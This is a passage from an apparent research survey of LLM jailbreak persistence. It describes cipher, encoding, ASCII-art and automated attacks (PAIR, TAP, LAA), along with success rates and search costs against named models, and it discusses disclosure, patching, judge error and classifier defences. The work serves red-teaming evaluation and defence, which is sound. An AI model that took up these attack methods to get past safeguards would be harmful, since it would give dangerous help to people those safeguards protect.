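Rivasseau's cipher study is the most recent strong evidence on commercial models. The jailbreak succeeded in five out of five attempts on both Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. On GPT-5.5 it succeeded in one of five attempts on its own, and in all five when combined with an older published jailbreak. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 it succeeded in four of five attempts, but the answers had little detail and often broke off, and Rivasseau regards that result as a proof of concept. With samples this small, even five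 successes in five attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 55%.

Rivasseau also found that the companies' classifiers did not stop the encrypted exchanges. For Claude, this is consistent with the findings of Zhu and colleagues, who tested a biology classifier. The Sonnet 4.5 answer that Rivasseau prints is about explosives, which a biology classifier might not have flagged even in plain English.

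### A possible fix after private disclosure

Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Rivasseau told the developers before publishing and did not release the code. Rivasseau reported the jailbreak to Anthropic in April 2026, then to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 May. OpenAI's support staff replied within days that they had passed the findings on. A researcher at Anthropic eventually agreed to circulate a detailed report internally, and Google did not reply.

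By 5 June, the Gemini 3 Flash preview was giving shorter answers with less harmful detail. Google may have made a targeted fix, but companies change preview models for many reasons. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Claude model that returns an error if a user tries to turn off its step-by-step reasoning. Rivasseau had told Anthropic that compulsory reasoning would be the easiest way to stop the current version of the jailbreak.

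Rivasseau would like to think that the report influenced Anthropic, but doesn't claim to know. Anthropic had other possible reasons for the change, and the release came less than three weeks after the second report. Compulsory reasoning is a more general fix than blocking a particular cipher, because it makes the model decode a request before answering, whichever alphabet the attacker uses. Rivasseau expects the current variant to fail on Fable 5 but gives no test result, and warns that encrypted text may still get past classifiers. The change doesn't protect older Claude models.

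### Old open-weight models

The newest study of encodings, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 1 November 2026), tested seven open-weight models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The researchers disguised requests with several methods, including Base64, ROT13 and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. An AI judge rated 62% of the answers to disguised requests as harmful or partly harmful, compared with 8% of the answers to plain requests.

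However, only 7% of the answers to disguised requests were fully harmful, and the rest of the 62% were incomplete or heavily hedged. The judge was itself one of the seven models, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. Niloy and Rahaman call the headline figure provisional. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60%, although other researchers found that it could not decode Base64 or ROT13. Its successes probably came from easier disguises such as leetspeak, or from the judge's leniency.

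Whatever the exact rate, no later patch could have lowered it, because fixes don't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

### Not retested

The table lists the main results by date. "Original" means a published jailbreak or a standard encoding, and "new variant" means the researchers changed the method or developed a new one.

| Date | Source | Encoding | Models | Result | Original or new variant |
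|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tencent study, described in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* | Caesar cipher | GPT-4 | 73.4% of answers unsafe | Original |
| February 2024 | Jiang and colleagues | ASCII art | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 | 78%, 32%, 52%, 76%, 20% | Original |
| January 2025 | *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* | A family of encodings | Leading open and closed models | Reported to work on all | New variant |
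| October 2025 | Yang and colleagues | ASCII art | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B | 12%, 11%, 43%, 27% | Original method |
| October 2025 | Yang and colleagues | ASCII art | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 | 41%, 25%, 61% | New variant |
| April 2026 | *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* | Base64 | Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | 21% and 18% of answers above a harm threshold | Original |
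| May 2026 | Zhu and colleagues | 19 cipher jailbreaks | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, with a biology classifier | Classifier stopped most; 52–92% of requests passed with some complex ciphers | Original |
| 2026 | Franco | Base64 and character ciphers, pooled with other templates | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 | 0.17%, 0.04% | Original |
| September 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | Ciphers | Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard (classifiers) | At most 2 in 100 requests blocked | Original |
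| September 2026 | Rivasseau | Ciphers learned in conversation | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash preview, GPT-5.5 | 5/5, 4/5 (little detail), 5/5, 1/5 (5/5 with an older jailbreak added) | New variant |
| November 2026 | Niloy and Rahaman | Leetspeak, Base64, ROT13 and others | Seven small open-weight models | 62% at least partly harmful, 7% fully harmful | Original |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows, because the studies used different requests, judges and numbers of tries. Rows for the same model would be more useful, but there are hardly any. The table has no results for commercial models against the original ArtPrompt after 2024, or against the new ASCII-art variant after 2025. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 resisted old Base64 and cipher templates, but nobody appears to have published results for either model against ASCII art or Rivasseau's ciphers.

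There seem to be no published success rates for individual encodings against the leading models of late 2026, but two new benchmarks are relevant. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares a system's responses to plain requests with its responses to disguised versions of them, and mentions encoding as one possible disguise. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that includes a test of whether refusals hold up under "common adversarial techniques".

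The index's overall score combines that test with four others and gives credit for answering harmless requests, so a high score wouldn't show that a model resists any particular encoding. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services, so its results may reflect classifiers as well as the models. To find out whether ArtPrompt still works, someone would have to run the 2024 code on a current model and report the result separately, preferably alongside the 2025 variant and the same requests in plain English.

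## Do published attacks still work on newer models?

Many published attacks still work on newer models, but less often in their original wording. The best-known old prompts have stopped working on some model families, while programs that write new prompts for each target have lost much less of their effect. Updates don't always help, and a few have made models easier to jailbreak.

### Successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen

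*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested three automated jailbreaks on successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. GPTFuzz starts from human-written jailbreaks and mutates them. PAIR, the adaptive method that still worked on Claude Opus 4.8, revises its prompts after each answer, and TAP does the same along several branches. All three date from late 2023. They generate new prompts for each target, so the results show whether the methods still work, not whether a developer has blocked a particular prompt.

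Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 versions from June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024. The November version resisted the attacks best, and the January version was weaker. Shen and colleagues also saw the average success rate of forum prompts drop to 10.3% on the November version. OpenAI seems to have lost some of its progress within three months, at least against automated attacks. Liu and colleagues didn't rerun the forum prompts, so the January version may still have refused them.

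Many programmers probably never used the November version. OpenAI lets them request either a dated version or a general name, which points to whichever version OpenAI chooses. The general name for GPT-3.5 pointed to the June 2023 version until 16 February 2024, when OpenAI switched it to the January 2024 version. Anyone who relied on the general name therefore never got the protection of the November version, the most resistant of the three.

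The January 2024 version of GPT-4 resisted all three attacks better than the other versions did. The April 2024 version was the weakest of the four against GPTFuzz, weaker than even the June 2023 version. GPT-4o improved more steadily, and its November 2024 version was the most resistant overall. Liu and colleagues think OpenAI must have worked on these attacks, because jailbreaks were so prominent by 2024. That is plausible, but a comparison of versions can't confirm it, since OpenAI changed many other things at the same time.

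Results for the open-weight families were mixed. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model resisted PAIR and TAP better than its Llama 2 counterpart, but it resisted GPTFuzz less well. Newer versions of the smallest Qwen model resisted attacks better than older ones. Among the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, however, the latest generation, Qwen 3, resisted attacks less well than its predecessors, and newer versions of the largest Qwen models were no safer than older ones.

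Some of the Llama results are hard to trust. Liu and colleagues included base models, which have had no safety training, yet the original Llama "rejected" nearly every harmful question when they asked it without an attack. A base model is more likely to ramble than to refuse, so the automated judge probably counted useless answers as rejections.

Liu and colleagues conclude that updates do not consistently improve robustness, which they measured with more than jailbreaks. They also tested whether small changes to a text made the models misclassify it, and whether false answers misled them. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did worst on many of those tests, although it resisted jailbreaks best. On jailbreaks alone, OpenAI's models did better than the conclusion suggests, but two updates clearly made them more vulnerable.

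Another experiment gives better evidence about causes because the researchers changed the model themselves. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples and then repeated the attacks. The model resisted all three attacks better than before, but it did worse on three of the classification tasks. Ordinary safety training can evidently weaken published attacks while also reducing other abilities. Later training to recover those abilities might undo some of the safety gain, which could explain why resistance sometimes drops between versions.

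### Forum prompts and adaptive programs on Llama

Running fixed prompts and adaptive programs on the same series of models is a better way to test the difference between wording and method. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 17 published attacks on nine models, using 160 questions that companies' usage policies forbid. The models included small chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2023, April 2024 and July 2024. Three of the attacks were the most popular prompts on Jailbreak Chat, the website that had since gone offline.

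| Attack | What it does | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asks the question plainly | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| Three forum prompts (average) | Uses fixed wording | 16% | 1% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | Mutates human-written prompts | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| PAIR | Revises prompts after each answer | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| TAP | Revises prompts along several branches | 44% | 47% | 43% |
| LAA | Adds text found by random search to a template | 88% | 88% | 55% |

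The forum prompts had practically stopped working by Llama 3. The model answered 39% of the same questions when the researchers asked them plainly, so the prompts even made it less likely to answer. Shen and colleagues had seen the same thing on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and Chu and colleagues likewise suspect that the Llama models recognise the prompts. The success rates of PAIR and TAP hardly changed over the three generations. With 160 questions, chance could produce differences of about 11 points, so even PAIR's fall from 48% to 41% may be due to chance.

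The averages combine questions that models readily answer with questions they usually refuse. Without a jailbreak, the nine models answered an average of 94% of questions about hiding the use of AI, but only 3% of questions about illegal activities. This is why PAIR's 41% average on Llama 3.1 looks barely higher than the rate without a jailbreak. On illegal activities alone, PAIR raised the success rate from zero to 50%, although the category has only ten questions. An attack can also have the highest average by getting answers that the model would readily give anyway. LAA had the highest overall rate on Llama 3.1, but its rate on illegal activities was just 10%.

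The old prompts still worked on some models. AIM, one of the three forum prompts, succeeded on every question with DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024, later than all three Llama models. It also succeeded on 99% of questions with the version of GPT-3.5 that Chu and colleagues tested and 62% with GPT-4. An attacker who finds that a prompt no longer works on one company's model can try it on another's.

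Chu and colleagues also tested Llama with unchanged prompts that the automated attacks had written for another model, Vicuna. These prompts succeeded on 28% of questions on average with each of the three generations, less often than plain questions did. LAA's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 88% to 21% with reused prompts. Much of the danger from released attack code therefore comes from its ability to adapt to each target, and an archive of its old prompts is far less useful to an attacker.

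Defenders can exploit the same difference. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, cut LAA's average success rate across the nine models from 87% to zero, probably because LAA reuses a recognisable template. Prompt Guard only cut the rate from 65% to 59% for TAP, which writes more varied and natural prompts. When Chu and colleagues combined eight defences, TAP still succeeded on 19% of questions, while the forum prompts and LAA never succeeded.

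### New combinations of public attacks

In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran the largest recent test of published ideas. They used 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources: 23 ways to frame a request, 21 additions such as a persona for the model, 17 ways to disguise text or convert it to another medium, and six follow-up messages. They made 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500 by hand.

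Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. If a combination worked on at least half the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 others. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted it as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

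| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert hadn't tailored them to a particular model, but knew from experience which building blocks tend to work. Both approaches succeeded most in the same domains, with a correlation of 0.93 across the two vulnerable models. The expert therefore seems to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but much more efficiently. Attackers don't need to invent anything new if familiar ideas still work in the right combination.

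The $58 for Grok 4.5 is what the researchers spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An attacker who stops after confirming one reliable jailbreak would spend an estimated $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They are useful for comparing models, but someone starting from scratch would also have to spend time building the tools.

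FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as effective "across every domain we tested". The technical results don't support that, because the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by random search would cost at least about $14,000, if one exists. This is a statistical bound based on the fact that when none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations do. But there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so about 300,000 could still work. The test shows that universal jailbreaks of this kind are rare on the two models, but it can't show that there are none.

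Timm and colleagues also left out programs that revise an attack based on the target's answers, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that such programs got harmful answers from Fable 5 on up to 5.0% of requests. The two results are consistent, because that rate is far below the 75% threshold.

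Timm and colleagues also tested three earlier models. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so their test can't show whether those models' successors are safer. The results for Grok changed more, with the expert's combinations including ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about the same number or more, and the random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall.

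This looks more like a fix for biology than for any method of attack. If Grok's developer had trained the model to resist the methods, we would expect fewer jailbreaks in chemistry and explosives too. A classifier that blocks dangerous biology would explain the pattern better, although Timm and colleagues don't say what the developer changed.

Timm and colleagues adapted public prompts because they thought developers had probably blocked the widely circulated ones. They don't appear to have tested that assumption, which they could have done by running some of the original prompts alongside their own versions. The results from Chu and colleagues support it for Llama 3 but not for DeepSeek-V3. Without results for the original prompts, FAR.AI's counts show how much an attacker can still do with public ideas, but not how much protection developers have gained by blocking published wording.

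FAR.AI has turned the same set of attacks into a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. To meet it, a developer must ensure that no known or easily discovered version of the attacks reliably produces usable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues argue that any developer could meet the standard, because rivals already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks. They deliberately set a low bar and don't claim that a model that passes is secure. The first version covers only static attacks.

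They credit the two strongest models' results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Davies, whose team at the UK's AI Security Institute tests models with their developers, reported similar progress in December 2025. Within six months, the time the team needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours. The team still broke every model, so a test that recorded only success or failure would have missed the improvement.

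### Results for late-2026 models

According to tests in the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gets help with chemical weapons 1.4% of the time and with biological weapons 2.9% of the time. The rates are 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. All three models came out in November 2026.

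These are rates per attempt. If attempts were independent, which they are not, at least one of ten biology attempts would succeed about 25% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 47% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon.

Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions with prizes, but keeps its benchmark items private so that developers can't train on them. Its results are therefore a good guide to how well safeguards cope with unfamiliar prompts, but they don't show whether last year's published prompts still work. In its November 2026 competition, which covered 24 models, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

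*LLM Rankings* from 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty programme for AI, shows how often current models fail tests using jailbreaks that researchers have already validated. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, failed 492 of 1,385 tests, or 36%. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 14% of the same number of tests. GPT-5 mini, an even older model, failed 17% of a slightly larger set.

GPT-5.4 looks much safer in Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, which tested 15 models. Single-message attacks succeeded against it only 2.74% of the time, but the rate rose to 24.68% when attackers could continue the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16%, while all three Amazon Nova models were less vulnerable in longer conversations than to single messages. The choice of attacks can change a model's apparent safety more than an upgrade does, so a lower attack success rate for a newer model on one company's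 test than for an older model on another's is not evidence of a fix.

### How to isolate the effect of disclosure

If an attack succeeds less often on a newer version of a model in the same test, that doesn't show that disclosure caused the drop. The developer may have improved the model's safety training for other reasons. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to test versions from before and after disclosure against three kinds of attack: the published prompt, new prompts that use the same method, and unrelated attacks. The unrelated attacks would show how much the model's resistance improved in general.

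Suppose the results were as follows. The figures are invented.

| Attack | Before disclosure | After disclosure | Fall | Extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published wording | 80% | 5% | 75 points | 60 points |
| New variants of the method | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 0 points |
| Unrelated attacks | 70% | 55% | 15 points | – |

The success rate of unrelated attacks fell by 15 points, so we can treat 15 points as the general improvement and subtract it from the other two falls. Economists use this calculation, called difference-in-differences, to estimate the effects of new laws and policies. The success rate of the published wording fell by an extra 60 points, which suggests that the developer blocked that prompt, while the new variants had no extra fall. A news report that the jailbreak's success rate had dropped from 80% to 5% would be true of the published prompt, but the disclosure would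 have made no difference to an attacker who reworded it.

The new variants also have to be new to the developer. If the researcher publishes them or includes them in the original report, the developer can block them one by one. The researcher could write them in advance, keep them private and test them on both versions of the model. The requests, number of tries, settings and judge would have to be the same in both tests.

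A small study could easily miss a partial fix to the method. With a separate set of 100 requests for each figure in the table, the 95% margin of error on the method's extra fall would be about 18 percentage points either way, so a patch that cut the success rate of new variants by 10 points might go undetected. With 1,000 requests per figure, the margin would be about 6 points. Using the same requests for every figure would usually reduce it further.

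The calculation also assumes that, without the disclosure, all three success rates would have fallen by the same amount. This fails if the unrelated attacks start near zero, because they have little room to fall. For example, forum prompts on Llama 2 started at 16%, so their success rate couldn't have fallen by more than 16 points.

A fix that works too broadly could also mislead the researcher. If a developer responds to a report about one cipher by making its model reason before every answer, that might weaken the unrelated attacks as much as the disclosed one. The researcher, who measures the effect of disclosure by the difference between the two, would then conclude that it had achieved nothing. If the researcher had reported the jailbreak privately to one developer, another company's models could provide a second comparison. A public release removes that option because every developer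 can respond to it.

No published study appears to have this design. Shen and colleagues came close in 2023, but they reported results for reworded prompts only on the last of the three GPT-3.5 versions they tested, and they had no unrelated attacks for comparison. Chu and colleagues compared fixed prompts with adaptive methods across three generations of Llama, but the forum prompts were probably public before Meta released the first of those models, so the study has no model from before the prompts were disclosed.

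Liu and colleagues suggest a similar comparison as future work, to distinguish fixes for particular attacks from general improvements. This wouldn't be very difficult for a researcher who planned it before disclosure. Afterwards it may be impossible, because companies withdraw old models and outsiders can then no longer test them.

FAR.AI saw encouraging changes in models after a private disclosure, though it didn't involve jailbreaks. According to its update *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, many leading models complied when asked to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. After FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro and two new models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, made far fewer attempts at such persuasion, with some rates falling by more than 50 percentage points. The developers may well have acted on the report, but without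 an unrelated behaviour for comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement they would have made anyway.

### Silent updates and moving tests

Google had kept the name Gemini 2.5 Pro for a model that now behaved differently. Anyone who tested the model under that name before and after the update, without knowing about it, might have attributed the difference to chance or to their own prompts. Tests that use an undated model name can also mix answers from two versions if the developer updates the model during testing.

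From late January 2024, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week to look for such changes. GPT-3.5's results shifted sharply between 12 and 19 February, the week in which OpenAI pointed the general model name to a newer version. GPT-4's results barely changed. They didn't have time to repeat every attack each week, so they tested only classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. The results show that weekly testing can detect a silent update, but not how often OpenAI silently fixes jailbreaks.

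Requesting a dated version of a model helps, but the developer can change a classifier outside the model without changing that date. Researchers could check for such changes by repeating a small set of attacks throughout a study. They would also need to record whether each refusal came from the model or a filter, where the service shows this.

A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. When Cisco turned on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast and left the rest of the test unchanged, the success rate of multi-message attacks fell by 44.83 percentage points. A researcher who compared an older model without reasoning to a newer one with it could mistake the effect of the setting for a major patch. The improvement might still be real for users if the developer had made reasoning the default, but it would disappear if an attacker could turn reasoning off.

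A model's security score can change because the test has changed. Between two monthly editions of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), which rank models by security, the score of the largest listed Qwen3.5 model fell from 92.37 to 77.58. The scores of two smaller Qwen3.5 models fell by about 18 and 11 points. Qwen3.5 models are open-weight, so their files don't change after release. The most likely explanation is that F5 changed its attacks or its scoring, although a company hosting the models could also have changed how it ran them.

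Researchers who track commercial models could therefore include, as a check, an open-weight model that they run themselves with the same files and settings each time. If an attack's success rate on that model changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed, and similar changes in the commercial models' results may have the same cause.

### What the automated judge adds

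Almost all these studies use an automated judge to decide which attacks succeeded, and judges make two kinds of error. Let s be the share of real successes the judge labels as successes, f the share of failures it labels as successes, and p the true success rate. The measured rate is then sp + f(1-p). If a newer version of a model lowers the true rate from p₁ to p₂, the measured fall is (s-f)(p₁-p₂).

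For the judge that Timm and colleagues used, s was 76.4% and f was 2.3%, based on 600 answers that people had labelled. If a patch cut an attack's true success rate from 80% to 5%, the rate measured with this judge would fall from about 62% to 6%, or 56 points instead of 75. The judge would understate the effect of the patch but would still show that the success rate had fallen.

That holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on both versions. An older model might refuse in one sentence, while a newer one writes a long, harmless answer on the same subject. A weak judge may count the long answer as a successful attack. The measured success rate could then rise even though the true rate fell.

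*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of answers that people had labelled. The best, JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. The judges from JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar did noticeably worse. On the second set, which left out plain refusals, the JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but Mu's figures imply that it counted 85 answers as successes, 30 of which human labellers had marked as failures.

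JADES may have had an advantage on the first set, because its developers also created that set. Mu ran five of the judges on the same underlying AI model to make the comparison fair, so the original versions may perform somewhat differently. Still, the JailbreakRadar judge's poor result is a reason to doubt the exact percentages that Chu and colleagues reported for Llama, though less of a reason to doubt that the forum prompts stopped working. A judge that is too generous tends to make attacks look more successful than they are, yet the prompts' success rate on Llama 3.1 was zero.

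Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping every model version's answers and judging them all again with the same judge whenever they add a new version. Developers' published figures for a new model and its predecessor are much harder to compare if the judge has changed and the old answers are no longer available.

Judging errors matter most when a study uses a strict threshold. In biology, FAR.AI's judge missed 20 of the 60 answers that people had labelled as jailbroken. If it missed a third of successful answers at random, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. In cybersecurity, where the judge missed 5 of 44, an equally effective jailbreak would score 89% and pass.

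The judge may therefore make biology safeguards look stronger than they are. It can't explain the whole difference between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, since ten combinations passed the biology threshold on Grok 4.3 with the same judge, and the most effective jailbreaks may produce answers that are easier to recognise. But the random search's failure to find a universal biology jailbreak for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

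## How is a fix made, and how fast can it be?

Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. How long that takes depends largely on whether the developer changes a filter, a classifier or the model itself, and on how carefully it tests the change.

### From report to retest

The developer first has to reproduce the jailbreak. This is harder than reproducing most software bugs because a jailbreak may work only some of the time. If it fails when the developer tries it, they may wrongly dismiss the report. A useful report therefore gives the exact prompts, the model version, the settings and the number of attempts.

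The developer then needs more examples of the same attack, so that the fix covers the method and not just one wording. A language model can write hundreds of variants by applying the method to other harmful requests.

Next, the developer trains a classifier or the model on these variants, mixed with harmless requests so that it doesn't learn to block everything that looks similar. Some fixes need no training. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions routes by which harmful content could enter or leave its products without triggering moderation. OpenAI closed them by changing the products' configuration.

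Before release, the developer tests the new version on attacks it left out of the training data and on harmless requests. To be 95% confident that a classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless request in a thousand, the developer would have to see it allow about 3,000 in a row. This test runs quickly, but the result is useful only if the requests resemble what customers send.

After the developer deploys a fix, someone has to try the jailbreak again. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, OpenAI writes that it reproduces, mitigates and retests the jailbreaks people report. A retest by the person who found the jailbreak would be more convincing, especially if it included variants the developer hasn't seen, since retrying only the reported prompt shows only whether that wording is blocked.

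### Training on a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defence could learn from very few examples of an attack. Attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release, so the researchers, some of them at Anthropic, proposed that developers plan for quick repairs instead of relying on an unbreakable defence.

The researchers used six attack methods, including PAIR, ciphers and conversations that lead gradually to a forbidden topic. For each method, a language model read a successful example, summarised its strategy and made 1,000 attempts to write similar prompts for other harmful requests. They used the results to build five kinds of defence for GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral.

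The best defence was a retrained version of Llama Guard 2, an open-weight classifier that screened each request before it reached the model. After training on one example of each attack method, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new prompts that used the same methods, and by 93.6% on altered versions of them. These are relative cuts, so an attack that had worked half the time would then work 0.2% of the time with the same method and 3.2% of the time with an altered version. For the cipher attack, the classifier trained on the Caesar cipher and ASCII codes, and the altered version used Morse code.

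Much of the improvement came from the machine-written variants. Attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average when the researchers trained the classifier only on the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when they added the full set of variants. Another defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also did well against the original methods but lost more of its effect against altered ones, roughly as we would expect from a defence that relies more on wording.

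Peng and colleagues found only a small rise in refusals of harmless requests, but those requests came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, with inappropriate content filtered out. The sample probably contained few of the borderline chemistry or security questions that a stricter classifier is most likely to block. The researchers also point out that Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on WildChat before, so some of its good performance on harmless requests may have come from adapting to that collection.

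The study measured speed in examples, not hours, and assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. The researchers also seem to have generated their test attacks before they retrained the defences. If so, PAIR could not revise its prompts against the new classifier, as a real attacker could. PAIR still sometimes worked on Claude Opus 4.8 in Franco's tests.

Peng and colleagues accept that quick repair is not enough if a single harmful answer could do great damage. Quick repair is better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer may notice and fix the weakness before the attacker finishes.

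Developers have since made similar repairs part of their ordinary work, as with Anthropic's classifier for the Fable 5 jailbreak. OpenAI also searches for attacks before anyone reports them. It used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 A100 chips running for a year, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It said it would keep running automated attacks after launch.

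### Ten months of weekly retraining

A classifier that works today may do worse as attackers change their prompts. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They took the jailbreaks from Jailbreak Chat and from Shen and colleagues' forum collection, which they relabelled because many of the original labels were wrong. The harmless requests came from WildChat.

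The jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' data came from places where people shared them, though the researchers describe the data as real user interactions. They used the popularity of each Jailbreak Chat prompt to simulate how it would have spread. They would have preferred a developer's own traffic, which is private.

A detector trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. The researchers then tried retraining it every week on new prompts that it had labelled itself, treating all of its labels as correct. People labelled only the first month's data.

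When the detector was set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. When it was set to wrongly flag 1%, retraining cut that share from 2.0% to 0.2%. Retraining therefore removed about nine-tenths of the misses without adding false alarms, while allowing ten times as many false alarms without retraining only halved them.

Training the detector on its own labels worked as well as having people label every prompt each week. This was possible because widely shared jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most of the new ones, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that the larger families of prompts lasted for months. A completely new method would be more of a problem, because the detector might label it harmless and then train on that mistake.

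Piet and colleagues built a second system to find new jailbreak methods. It separates the possible jailbreak in a suspicious prompt from the request, attaches the jailbreak to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. This system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, so it was less accurate overall than the retrained detector. But it was better at catching unfamiliar attacks, such as the strings generated by Zou and colleagues' program. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts.

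The 0.3% figure doesn't measure how often a determined attacker would succeed today. The study covered single messages written by people, and assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. An attacker could instead use a program that keeps rewriting a prompt until it gets through.

### Why developers update classifiers first

Piet and colleagues note that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A developer can update a separate classifier much more often, and has less to test afterwards. A chat model has to write code, translate and answer medical questions, and retraining can damage any of these abilities, as Liu and colleagues saw with Qwen2. A classifier does only one task, so the developer mainly needs to check which attacks it catches and which harmless requests it blocks.

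Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" make such updates easier. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution, and a language model generates training examples from it. Classifiers trained on these examples check both requests and answers. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can amend the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

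According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of Anthropic's results, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack it, and it held out for five days against 339 active participants, who made more than 300,000 attempts. Four people eventually passed all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic considered a true universal jailbreak. The successful techniques included ciphers and role-play, both already well known.

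Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in 2026, presents a more efficient successor. In it, Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, so the company will presumably have to keep updating this version too.

### What developers did with government testers' reports

The UK's AI Security Institute has probably given developers more detailed private reports of jailbreaks than any other outside group whose work is public. Davies describes how the institute found and reported attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, and helped the two companies fix them.

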